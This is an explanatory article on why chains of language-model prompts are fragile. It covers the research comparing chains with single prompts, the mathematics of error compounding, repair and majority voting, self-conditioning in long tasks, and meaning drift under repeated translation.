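# Why chains of language-model prompts are fragile, and whether explicit intermediate plans make them more reliable and easier to audit

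## What is a prompt chain, and why do people build them?

A prompt chain is a fixed sequence of calls to a language model in which the output of one call becomes input to the next. For example, a program might use one call to summarize a contract, a second to list the risks in the summary, and a third to write a letter to the client from that list. Developers usually split up a job this way because they hope several small tasks will go better than one big one, and because they want to be able to inspect the work partway through. A chain can achieve one of these goals without the other, since it could improve the final letter without making it much clearer how the letter was produced, or show all the intermediate work and still produce a bad letter.

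### Calls, prompts and chance

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. The input text is called the prompt, and it can contain an instruction, worked examples, a document to work on, or all of these. Producing one finished answer from a prompt is a language-model call.

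The drawing, which programmers call sampling, is the main reason why the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score $z_i$, and the software turns scores into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose there are only two candidates, with scores 2 and 1. At *T* = 1 the first has a 73% chance, at *T* = 0.5 it has 88%, and as *T* approaches zero the second candidate all but disappears.

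Lowering the temperature does not remove all of the variation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in its documentation that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of 0.0. Developers also cannot lower the temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, where Anthropic's interface returns an error for any value other than the default.

A call also has no access to earlier calls unless somebody supplies their contents. Anthropic's interface is stateless by default, so a developer who wants to continue a conversation sends all of it again with each request. Each call in a chain therefore has to work with what the program puts into its prompt and what the model learned in training. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2, 2026 announce a test version of an alternative, in which the company's server keeps the conversation for a few minutes, but developers have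 to switch it on.

### From customer reviews to a monthly report

For example, the manager of an online kitchen appliance shop might want a two-page report on the complaints in the 200 customer reviews the shop received in March. A developer writes four prompts and a short script that runs them in order: extract the complaints, group them, draft a section on each group, and edit the sections into a report. Each of the four model calls is a step, and a handoff is the point where one step's output goes into the next step's prompt.

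*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, defines a prompt template as a function with one or more variables that text will replace. Its example is an instruction to classify a tweet as positive or negative, followed by a slot for the tweet. It defines a prompt chain as two or more templates used in succession, with the output of the first filling the slot in the second. In the shop's chain, the second template would be "Group these complaints by theme" and a slot for the list from the first step.

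Now follow a single review through. A customer writes: "Lid leaks if you fill it to the top line. Support sent a new one in two days though, and that one's fine." The extraction step turns this into one line of a long list:

> The kettle lid leaks when full.

The grouping step receives the list and returns, among other themes:

> Leaks: 14 complaints, mostly kettle lids, a few coffee-machine tanks.

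From this the drafting step produces:

> Leaks were the most common problem in March. Fourteen customers reported water escaping, in most cases from the lid of a kettle.

And the editing step, which has to fit everything into two pages, shortens it:

> Leaking kettle lids drew the most complaints in March.

| Step | What its prompt contains | What it returns | What it has no access to |
|---|---|---|---|
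| Extract | Instruction, all 200 reviews | A list of complaints | What later steps will do with the list |
| Group | Instruction, the list of complaints | Themes with a short description and a count | The reviews, including any praise in them |
| Draft | Instruction, the themes | One section per theme | The reviews and the individual complaints |
| Edit | Instruction, the draft sections | The finished report | Everything before the draft |

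The first step's output omits the replacement kettle, which the customer liked, so later steps have no record of it. The editing step can polish a sentence about fourteen customers, but it can't check the number without the reviews. Later steps don't receive earlier instructions either. If the extraction prompt says to skip complaints about delivery, nothing in the drafting step's input shows that delivery is missing from the themes. The developer could paste the original reviews into all four prompts, making the prompts longer, but this chain does not do that.

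All three handoffs here are free text, and nothing checks or corrects the outputs along the way. A chain like this is an end-to-end chain, and a developer can make it stricter in several ways. One is to impose a schema on a handoff, which is a formal description of the fields and types the output must have. For the extraction step, the schema might require a record for each complaint with a review number, a product name and the complaint itself. Another is to add a validation step, a check at a handoff that can reject or correct an output, done by ordinary code or by another model. For instance, a few lines of code could confirm that every review number in the list belongs to a real review from March.

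The developer can also write part of the report in advance as a template and have the model fill only the slots, as in "In March, [number] customers reported [problem]." This differs from a prompt template, whose slots the program fills before calling the model. A more ambitious option is an explicit plan, a structured object that specifies which operations will run, in what order and on what inputs.

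### Where chaining came from

Before people chained language-model prompts, researchers had long chained tasks done by human workers on crowdsourcing platforms, where many people each do a small paid task online. The researchers split a complex job into pieces and used the results of one piece as input to another. In Find-Fix-Verify, a 2010 workflow for editing text, some workers marked passages that needed work, others rewrote them, and a third group checked the rewrites.

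Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) applied the idea to language models in *AI Chains*, which first circulated in October 2021. They proposed giving each call a smaller task to address weaknesses of the models of that time. The models did badly on problems that took several steps of reasoning, their errors and repetitions built up in long outputs, and small changes in a prompt's wording could change the result.

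Wu and colleagues collected 73 demonstrations of language models from company websites, social media and published papers to find out what one call could reasonably do, and sorted them into eight primitive operations. Rewriting was the most common, with 26 demonstrations, followed by factual queries (11), information extraction (9), free generation (8), listing ideas (8), classification (6), merging several points into one text (4) and splitting a text into points (1). The last two are probably rare because they are mostly useful for connecting other operations, and most of these demonstrations did only one thing. The researchers did not regard the list as complete.

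Each operation came with a default prompt template, a default temperature (0.7 for listing ideas, 0.0 for classification), and code that parsed the output, for example by splitting a numbered list into separate items. The researchers' main example turns blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly review with concrete advice. The first step splits the feedback into three problems (too much text on the slides, no clear structure, no contact with the audience). The second step runs once for each problem and lists suggestions. The third writes a paragraph from the problems and suggestions. The third prompt does not include the original feedback, and the researchers noted that leaving things out along the way can lose information.

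They also built an interface that showed the chain as a diagram. Users could rewrite a step's prompt, edit the data passed between steps, or change how the steps were connected.

The researchers then tested the chaining interface with 20 people at a large software company, seeking potential users rather than machine-learning experts. Each participant did one task twice, once in the chaining interface and once in "Sandbox," a plain text box with a run button. Some rewrote Alex's feedback, and the others made English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris. The researchers balanced the order of the two interfaces and allowed up to 25 minutes for each attempt. Both interfaces used Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model, which was roughly comparable to GPT-3 and far weaker than what a developer would use today.

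Two outside raters compared each participant's two results without knowing which interface had produced which. One preferred the chained result 85% of the time and the other 80%. Participants also rated chaining above Sandbox on a seven-point scale, giving it 6.0 against 5.0 for meeting the task's goal, 6.2 against 4.5 for control, and 6.0 against 3.6 for helping them think the task through. They took slightly longer with chaining, averaging 14.6 minutes against 12.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine participants found the chains more complex and harder to learn, and four had trouble working out how a change in one place would affect the final result.

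The better results came from people working with a chain that the researchers had designed beforehand, so these numbers don't simply compare a chain with a single prompt. In the chaining interface, 77% of participants' interventions refined existing text, compared with 41% in Sandbox, where they more often threw the output away or wrote their own. Even in Sandbox, nine of the ten people who rewrote the feedback worked in two stages, first getting suggestions and then merging them.

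A case study in the same paper comes closer to testing a chain by itself. Wu and colleagues used a chain to look for design errors in the code of five charts. The chain identified the broken rule in all five and proposed a useful fix for two, while single prompts produced correct reasoning about at most one chart. This evidence is limited because the study covered only five charts and one of the researchers judged the results.

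Letting users inspect the intermediate steps was part of the idea from the beginning. The paper's subtitle describes the interaction as "transparent and controllable," and participants in the study did step in. People making flashcards deleted topics unrelated to travel, such as education, before the next step could turn them into sentences. One participant said that chaining "lift[ed] up the hood." The study measured transparency by asking participants how much they agreed that the system was transparent about how it arrived at its result and that they could roughly track its progress. Chaining scored 5.4 out of 7. That score reflects participants' impressions, and the researchers did not test whether participants were right about where a given sentence had come from.

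In a follow-up study, *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), three designers and one developer built their own chains with a visual editor. Their chains had 5.5 nodes on average, counting helper nodes that ran ordinary code. They had other reasons for chaining besides getting around the model's limits. One participant split a generator of summer activities into a general idea generator and a classifier for summer, so that they could swap the classifier later. Another had the model produce three story outlines, because its first output was often not the best, and picked one before the model wrote any paragraphs.

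### One long prompt, a chain, or an agent

The shop could also put all four instructions and all 200 reviews into one call and ask for the finished report. This single-prompt baseline is the natural comparison for a chain. The model then has every review available as it writes each sentence, and it may well extract and group complaints along the way. But there are no handoffs, so neither the developer's code nor the manager can check or change the complaints before the model writes the report.

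Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024) uses "agent" for systems in which the model decides which steps to take and which tools to use, and "workflow" for systems that follow predefined code paths. A prompt chain is the simplest workflow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, based on whether the system or the model decides the order of execution. The shop's chain extracts, groups, drafts and edits every time. An agent given a search tool and the goal of producing the monthly report might reread the kettle reviews, look up the number of returned kettles, or skip the grouping, and it might do something else the next month.

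Real systems mix the two. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose systems were in production or in a pilot with real users. Sixteen of the 20 used predefined workflows, citing control and human oversight, although everyone involved called the systems agents. One system, which prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians, always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks in that order, but the model works on its own within each stage. In an accompanying survey, 68% of deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks between April and November 2025, and they warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each design is.

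The reasons for choosing a chain seem to have shifted since *AI Chains*. In 2024 Anthropic still described the main goal of prompt chaining as accuracy. The developer accepts a slower answer so that each call has an easier task. Even then, the company thought a single well-prepared call was usually enough for many applications. As of autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Claude handles most multistep reasoning internally, and that explicit chaining remains useful for inspecting intermediate outputs or enforcing a particular pipeline. This is a vendor's advice about its own models, and no experiment accompanies it. If it is right, the shop's best remaining reason for running four steps is to let someone read the list of complaints before the model turns it into prose.

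## Does a chain do better than a single prompt?

The usual argument for a chain is that a model works better when it has less to do at once. Anthropic's *Chain prompts*, an older documentation page, compared a prompt with many tasks to juggling, where each extra ball makes a drop more likely. In the kitchen shop's chain, the grouping step has one short instruction, and the developer can read its themes before the next step runs. If the themes are wrong, the developer knows which prompt to look at first.

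Each handoff in a chain can lose something a later step needs, as when the extraction step lost the replacement kettle. Each extra call also takes time and money and gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Whether the shorter instructions make up for these drawbacks has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on the model and on the strength of the single prompt used for comparison.

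### Two case studies from working systems

In *Prompt Chaining in Practice*, Lazarev (2025) tested a chain that writes monthly digests of academic research. The first step sorts a month's papers into five themes based on their titles and abstracts. The second runs once per theme and writes a paragraph of about 150 words. The third joins the paragraphs and adds a short conclusion about where the research is heading. For comparison, Lazarev wrote a single long prompt for the whole job and refined it over several rounds to make it a strong baseline. Both systems worked on education papers from July 2025, and an expert in the field wrote a reference digest by hand.

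The single prompt failed in three of its six runs. In two of them, the model summarized the five themes but never assembled the summaries into a finished section. These were structural errors, which are visible in the form of the output, and a simple check might have caught them. In the third failure, the model wrote a well-organized report that missed what the July papers were about. Lazarev considers this kind of semantic error, where the output is well formed but its content is wrong, more dangerous than no output at all.

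The chain succeeded, but Lazarev ran it only once, and a chain that fails half the time would have a 50% chance of passing a single trial. Three failures in six runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Reliably telling a 50% failure rate from a 10% one would take about 20 runs of each method.

The two methods also had somewhat different assignments. The chain's last prompt asks for a concluding analysis, while the published version of the single prompt doesn't, although Lazarev lists the missing conclusion among the faults of the two incomplete digests. The published single prompt also names finance as the field. The paper does not identify the model. The chain's digest scored 0.507 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the expert's wording a text reproduces in the same order, and the three successful single-prompt digests averaged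 0.486. One chained digest is too few to tell whether that gap is larger than the ordinary variation between runs. The study usefully describes how a long prompt can fail, but it doesn't establish how much less often a chain does.

*A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (Dhingra, Menon and Antony, 2026) describes a larger project at an Australian wholesale distributor. The team used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to write the design documents that developers need before connecting two business systems. The work went through six stages, from studying approved examples to a final review, and people checked the output after every stage. Across fifteen documents, writing time fell from 793 hours to 300. Reviewers accepted 74.3% of the generated content without correction. The rate was 91% for the simplest document and averaged 62.5%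 for the most complex group.

All of these figures compare the six-stage process with writing by hand. Dhingra and colleagues report that the team's initial single-pass prompts produced generic text, silently skipped sections and relied on unstated assumptions. They don't give the number of attempts, the accuracy or the hours spent, so the claim that splitting up the task worked better rests on the team's recollection. The final process also supplied approved examples and company standards as reference material, and added human checks. Dhingra and colleagues think this reference material improved quality more than refining the wording of the prompts did, and their data can't separate its effect from that of the stages.

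### A planner, an executor and a critic

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested chains and single models on the same multiple-choice questions, with 263 from AGIEval (standardized exams), 127 from PythonIO (programming) and 283 from LogiQA (logic). The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model, which Barrak calls version 3.5 in one place and version 4 in others.

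Each chain had three steps. A "planner" proposed an answer (not a plan, despite its name), an "executor" answered the question after seeing that proposal, and a "critic" reviewed the result and gave the final answer. Barrak tried eight combinations of models in these roles, each in two versions. In the simple version, every step received the question and the current answer and returned a letter. The structured version, which Barrak calls accountable, added defined roles, a consistent format for handoffs and a record of each step's answer.

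Barrak concludes that unstructured chains fall below a competent single model. This is true if the competent model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, since none of the eight simple chains beat Gemini alone on any benchmark. The worst losses came on PythonIO when a weaker model had the last word. Two chains that began with Gemini and ended with GPT-4o scored 71.7%, while Gemini alone scored 99.2%. But the picture changes when the same model fills all three roles:

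| Model | Benchmark | Alone | Simple chain | Structured chain | Planner's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AGIEval | 43.7% | 57.4% | 77.2% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o | PythonIO | 69.3% | 73.2% | 89.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | LogiQA | 67.5% | 71.5% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | AGIEval | 58.2% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 13.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | PythonIO | 53.5% | 61.4% | 97.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | LogiQA | 79.5% | 79.6% | 79.5% | 22.0% |
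| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AGIEval | 92.4% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PythonIO | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LogiQA | 84.5% | 81.3% | 85.2% | 15.2% |

*The planner's error rate covers every structured chain in which that model went first, including chains that mixed models.*

Even a chain with no structure usually matched or beat the model it was built from. GPT-4o did better in a simple chain than alone on all three benchmarks, and Claude did better on two and about the same on LogiQA. Only Gemini lost accuracy, by at most about three points.

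Structured handoffs raised accuracy in 17 of the 24 comparisons with simple chains and lowered it in five. The largest gain was 36 points, for three Claude steps on PythonIO, while the average gain on LogiQA was under two points. Barrak credits the handoff, but this is doubtful because most of the 36-point gain was already present in the planner's answers, which come before any handoff. On PythonIO, Claude was wrong 3.9% of the time as planner and 46.5% of the time when working alone, although it saw only the question in both cases. A change in the prompt or in how the software read the answers seems a more likely cause. GPT-4o on AGIEval is a better example of later steps helping. It was wrong 40.5% of the time as planner, but the full chain of three GPT-4o steps was wrong only 22.8% of the time.

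Barrak also calls the planner's error rate the strongest predictor of a chain's failure. This is partly due to the scoring rule, which counts any question that all three steps get wrong as a planning failure, even if the question is too hard for every model. Later steps changed little overall. Depending on the model and role, they corrected a wrong answer in 1.3% to 10.0% of cases and made a correct one wrong in 0.25% to 1.9%.

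The best structured chains scored slightly higher than Gemini alone. A chain of three Gemini steps got three more questions right on AGIEval and two more on LogiQA. Barrak estimates that structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model.

### Comparisons that count the cost

A model that answers three times has more opportunity to reason than a model that answers once, so a chain can win simply by spending more. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both sides the same allowance. They also offered a mathematical argument for expecting the single call to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single call can read, and *M* the message that one step writes from *C* and passes on. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

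$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reason is that anyone who has *C* can write *M* from it and then answer exactly as the next step would. The lowest achievable error rate with *C* is therefore no higher than with *M*. In the shop's case, a single call with all 200 reviews could write the list of themes and work from that, whereas the drafting step can't recover the reviews from the themes.

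The argument assumes that a model makes the best possible use of the text, but real models can overlook things in a long input. It also doesn't apply if a later step receives the original text again or looks up something new. Tran and Kiela therefore expected chains to match single prompts when a model has trouble using its input.

Tran and Kiela compared a single call with a chain on questions that require linking several facts. They used four models and gave both methods the same cap, between 100 and 10,000 thinking tokens (those a model uses to reason before it answers) per question. In the chain, a planner split up the question, a series of workers shared the token allowance, and a final step combined their results. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single call averaged 41.8% correct and the chain 37.9%. Raising the cap to 10,000 hardly changed either score. The chain was ahead only at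 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela consider too few for useful reasoning. For the two Gemini models, the token use was matched only approximately, because Google's interface does not give exact control over how much they think.

The two methods failed in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 of 1,175 questions correctly only with the single call, and 72 only with the chain. The chain's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single call's. The extra material sometimes turned up an answer the single call had missed and sometimes led away from the question.

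Tran and Kiela then corrupted the input for one of the models, Qwen3-30B. The chain did clearly better when they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, but the single call still did better at 30%. The chain never did better when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. If this carries over to other tasks, a chain is more likely to help with badly garbled text than with text that includes some irrelevant material.

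In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) let each method use as many tokens as it needed and recorded the number. A short chain, in which a model drafts an answer, criticizes it and revises it, was compared with a single call using a step-by-step prompt. Averaged over five open-weight models, the chain scored 4.6 percentage points higher on programming problems and 1.9 points higher on mathematics, but no higher on chess puzzles. It used about twice as many tokens as the single call. Two other methods, picking the best of three answers and having two copies of the model debate, used roughly three to four times as many tokens as the single call and gained no more than 4.2 points on any benchmark.

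These averages hide large differences between models. Picking the best of three answers raised one model's programming score by 18 points and lowered another's by four. The 18-point gain was measured against the step-by-step prompt, which had lowered that model's score. Compared with the plain task prompt, the gain was 7.5 points.

Leins and colleagues also gave every method the same maximum budget for automatic prompt tuning. On the programming problems, tuning raised the step-by-step prompt's score from 20% to 82% on a small validation set. Almost any chain would have looked impressive against the untuned prompt, which is a reason to be wary of comparisons where researchers put most of their effort into the chain.

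### What stronger models change

Weak models seem to gain the most from having their work split up. For example, *EffGen* (2026) describes a system for building agents from small models and tests it with Qwen2.5-7B, which can run on a good home computer. It reports an average success rate of 62.5% for single prompts and 86% for chains of three or four steps, on tasks that included research, analysis and writing code. The chains called the model several times rather than once, so extra computation may explain part of the difference.

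In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations to find when dividing the work stops helping. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets constant. Teams can talk back and forth in ways a fixed chain can't, but they too have to condense what they know into messages. Adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. The best team improved on the single agent by 81% in financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but every type of team did worse than the single agent on a planning task where each move depended on earlier ones. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the researchers present the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design and don't claim it holds universally.

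The rule didn't transfer well to customer service. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of three in about 7,950 simulated conversations, limiting the team's tokens based on how many the single agent had used. The team did worse in 12 of 13 valid pairings of a model with a type of business, and tied in the other. It did worse even in the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent in those two cases, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

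This team was seriously handicapped because its planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools. Only another agent had them. That agent received orders to change records but carried out only about a quarter of them exactly as written. Yang and Shi had built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about the harm from withholding context than about teams in general.

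Some of that cost is avoidable. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that one model playing every role in turn in a single conversation matched or slightly beat teams built from copies of the same model. It was also much cheaper, because the software could reuse its processing of the earlier text. The shop could likewise send its four instructions one after another in the same conversation. The model would still have the reviews when it wrote the final report, and the developer could read the list of complaints before sending the next instruction.

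Anthropic has moved in a similar direction and now advises relying less on chaining for models that control how long they think and when they delegate part of a job. For these models, it often prefers a general instruction to think thoroughly over a step-by-step plan written by hand. Its main example of a chain is the draft, review and revise pattern that Leins and colleagues tested, with a separate call for each stage so that a developer can save the result, score it or choose a different next step.

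In a December 2026 blog post, *Make It Show You the Middle*, Bryson points out that Anthropic's remaining reasons for chaining (inspection and a fixed sequence of steps) are unrelated to any weakness in the model. Bryson recommends that someone who only wants fewer mistakes first add a line to the single prompt asking the model to check its answer. Anthropic also recommends this for most of its models, but warns that Claude Opus 5 already checks its own work and may check too much if asked.

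## How does an error in one step reach the final output?

Suppose the grouping step in the kitchen shop's chain counts 14 complaints about leaks when there were only 9. The drafting step has no reviews to check against, so it repeats the number. Because 14 is the highest count on the list, it also writes that leaks were the most common problem. The editing step cuts the number to save space but keeps the ranking. The manager reads that leaking kettle lids drew the most complaints in March and can't tell from that sentence that there was a miscount.

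The drafting and editing steps both followed their instructions. How often an error reaches the final output depends on how often the chain's steps make mistakes and whether anything later can correct them.

### The simplest model

Assume that every step is right with the same probability *a*, that errors in different steps are independent, and that no step ever repairs an earlier mistake. A chain of *n* steps then gives a correct result only if every step is correct, which has probability

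$$P(\text{correct}) = a^n$$

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the shop's four-step chain succeeds 81% of the time and a ten-step chain 60% of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that a 100-step chain has only a 37% chance of success even when each step is 99% accurate.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a chain can get before its chance of success falls to some level *s*:

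$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln a}$$

A chain has an even chance of success at about 14 steps if each step is 95% accurate, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that is hard to notice in a single step can therefore make a big difference to a long chain.

The assumption that all steps are equally accurate is the easiest to drop, because we can multiply their separate accuracies together. Three steps at 99% and one at 83% also average 95%, and the four-step chain still succeeds about 81% of the time. But the developer's choice of which step to improve now matters, because raising the weak step to 95% lifts the chain's success rate to 92%, while making one of the others perfect adds less than one percentage point.

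Independence is less realistic, since some inputs are harder than others. If every step always succeeds on half of the inputs and succeeds 90% of the time on the other half, the average success rate per step is again 95%. But a chain of ten steps succeeds on 67% of inputs, more than the simple formula predicts, because the failures are concentrated on the hard inputs.

### What repair changes

Now let each step break a share *e* of the sound outputs it receives and repair a share *r* of the faulty ones. If $x_t$ is the share of faulty outputs after step *t*, then

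$$x_{t+1} = (1-r)\,x_t + e\,(1-x_t)$$

The share stops changing when steps repair as many outputs as they break, so that $r x = e(1-x)$. Solving for *x* gives

$$x = \frac{e}{e+r}$$

If each step introduces an error into 5% of the correct reports it receives and repairs 20% of the faulty ones, the share of faulty reports levels off at 20%. At that point, 200 of every 1,000 reports are faulty, and each further step repairs 40 of them and introduces errors into 40 of the 800 correct ones. If a chain starts without errors, 19% of its reports are faulty after ten steps. Without repair, 40% would be faulty.

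The formula also shows when another review step is worth adding. At these rates, a reviewer improves a set of drafts if 30% are faulty but makes it worse if only 10% are.

A single repair rate is a simplification, because a step can repair some mistakes and not others. The shop's editing step could correct a misspelled product name, but it can't correct the leak count without the reviews.

### Asking three times and taking a vote

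Another way to fight compounding is to run each step several times and keep the majority answer. If a single try is right with probability *a*, at least two of three independent tries are right with probability

$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a)$$

This raises each step's success rate from 95% to 99.3%, so a ten-step chain succeeds 93% of the time instead of 60%, but it takes three times as many calls.

The gain depends on the tries failing independently. If a review is ambiguous, or the prompt leaves out something the model needs, all three tries may give the same wrong answer. Patel and colleagues model this by supposing that with probability $\rho$ all the tries succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. If $p$ is the error rate of one try, the error rate after voting is

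$$(1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}} + \rho\,p$$

where $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the error rate for independent votes. More votes shrink the first term but not the second. Patel and colleagues report correlations of 0.42 for repeated calls to the same model, 0.18 when they varied the temperature, and 0.08 when they used models from different families. Applying their formula to a ten-step chain with 95% accuracy per try gives:

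| Correlation between tries | Success over ten steps, three votes | Success over ten steps, unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 93% | 100% |
| 0.08 (different model families) | 90% | 96% |
| 0.18 (varied temperature) | 86% | 91% |
| 0.42 (same model) | 77% | 81% |

This undercuts the paper's main claim, which is that up to 13 votes reduce a 5% error rate to 3.4 errors per million. At a correlation of 0.08, the formula gives at least 4,000 errors per million. With 13 votes, the highest tolerable correlation under the formula is only about 0.00005. The paper's figure of about 0.99 comes from an algebra error.

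Voting also needs answers that software can compare. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* that simple majority voting requires exact matches and assumes the most frequent answer is right. Three runs of the shop's grouping step would probably produce three differently worded lists of themes. The developer could use voting for smaller questions instead, such as whether a particular review mentions a leak.

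The most impressive use of voting so far relies on very small questions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call chose one move and received only the information needed for it. The software kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. With two competing answers, the correct one wins with probability

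$$\frac{a^k}{a^k + (1-a)^k}$$

If each vote is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99% chance. The system also discarded badly formatted answers, because a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too, and such answers could share the same mistake.

The method finished the puzzle without error, using fairly small models that did not reason before answering. It needs steps small enough that the right answer is at least as likely as any wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues also started with a task already divided into steps, each with one correct move, and few office tasks come that way.

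### Models that continue their own mistakes

Errors would compound even if a model were as reliable at step 100 as at step 1. Sinha and colleagues tested whether reliability stays constant across steps. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge from outside the prompt.

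Sinha and colleagues tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on keeping a running total over many turns. Most were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have had an 86% chance. The larger models lasted longer, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Wrong totals carried over from earlier turns don't fully explain this drop, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to whatever total it had.

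To find out why models became less accurate over a long task, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from training models to predict likely text, because a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

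Making the models bigger only partly helped. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their earlier answers were all correct, but they still got worse as the share of wrong answers grew. Reasoning before answering helped much more. With thinking switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning taught these models to aim for a correct answer rather than a plausible continuation, and because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

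Other remedies helped less. Asking models to check their previous total before each turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy then dropped more sharply. Majority voting with Gemma3 12B helped only slightly, in contrast to the puzzle result. Perhaps the votes shared the same errors, though the experiment did not test this. Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt helped considerably, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on anything older.

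Self-conditioning starts only after the first mistake, so it makes flawed runs worse without changing the chance of a flawless one. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar happened in roughly 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark. They acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

If the shop sends all four instructions in one conversation, the model's context keeps the reviews but also the model's own bad list of complaints. Separate calls drop most of this history, but each call still has to build on the output it receives from the previous one.

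A wrong value can also persist without causing new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process a ledger one record at a time and number the records. In 20 runs of 400 steps, the model never misnumbered a record. Serval then raised one number in the history by ten, at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number and was still ten too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. When Serval put the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps, so the model could evidently use the right number but needed it supplied from outside.

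Irrelevant text was enough to cause the initial error. When Serval inserted a block of it before each record, the count went wrong in every run. In a later test with the same kind of disruption, 15 of 20 runs went wrong without a reminder of the true count, and no runs went wrong with a reminder.

Newer models can complete many more steps before they fail. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that answered directly managed six at most, while GPT-5 with thinking managed 2,176. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120.

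Models still do worse on longer tasks when the work is harder. *ExeWorldBench* (October 2026) has models write code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through the Codex coding tool. The drop doesn't show that self-conditioning is the cause, because a scene with more stages is also a harder program to write.

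### What repeated rewriting does to a text

The running total has one correct value, but chains mostly pass on prose, which can become inaccurate a little at a time. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 texts each from news articles, book summaries and film scripts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then split each result into individual facts and checked them against the original.

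One of the news stories was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. The story was translated back and forth between English and Thai. In the version after ten rounds, a bus was fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, followed by an explosion.

Translation into French did much less damage. On the news articles, Llama lost on average more than four times as much accuracy per round with Thai as with French. Mixing languages and models was worse still. In a chain that ran through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order and switched between the two models at random, only about 5% of the facts in the output matched the original after ten rounds. The figure was 4% after 100 rounds, so nearly all the damage came in the first ten.

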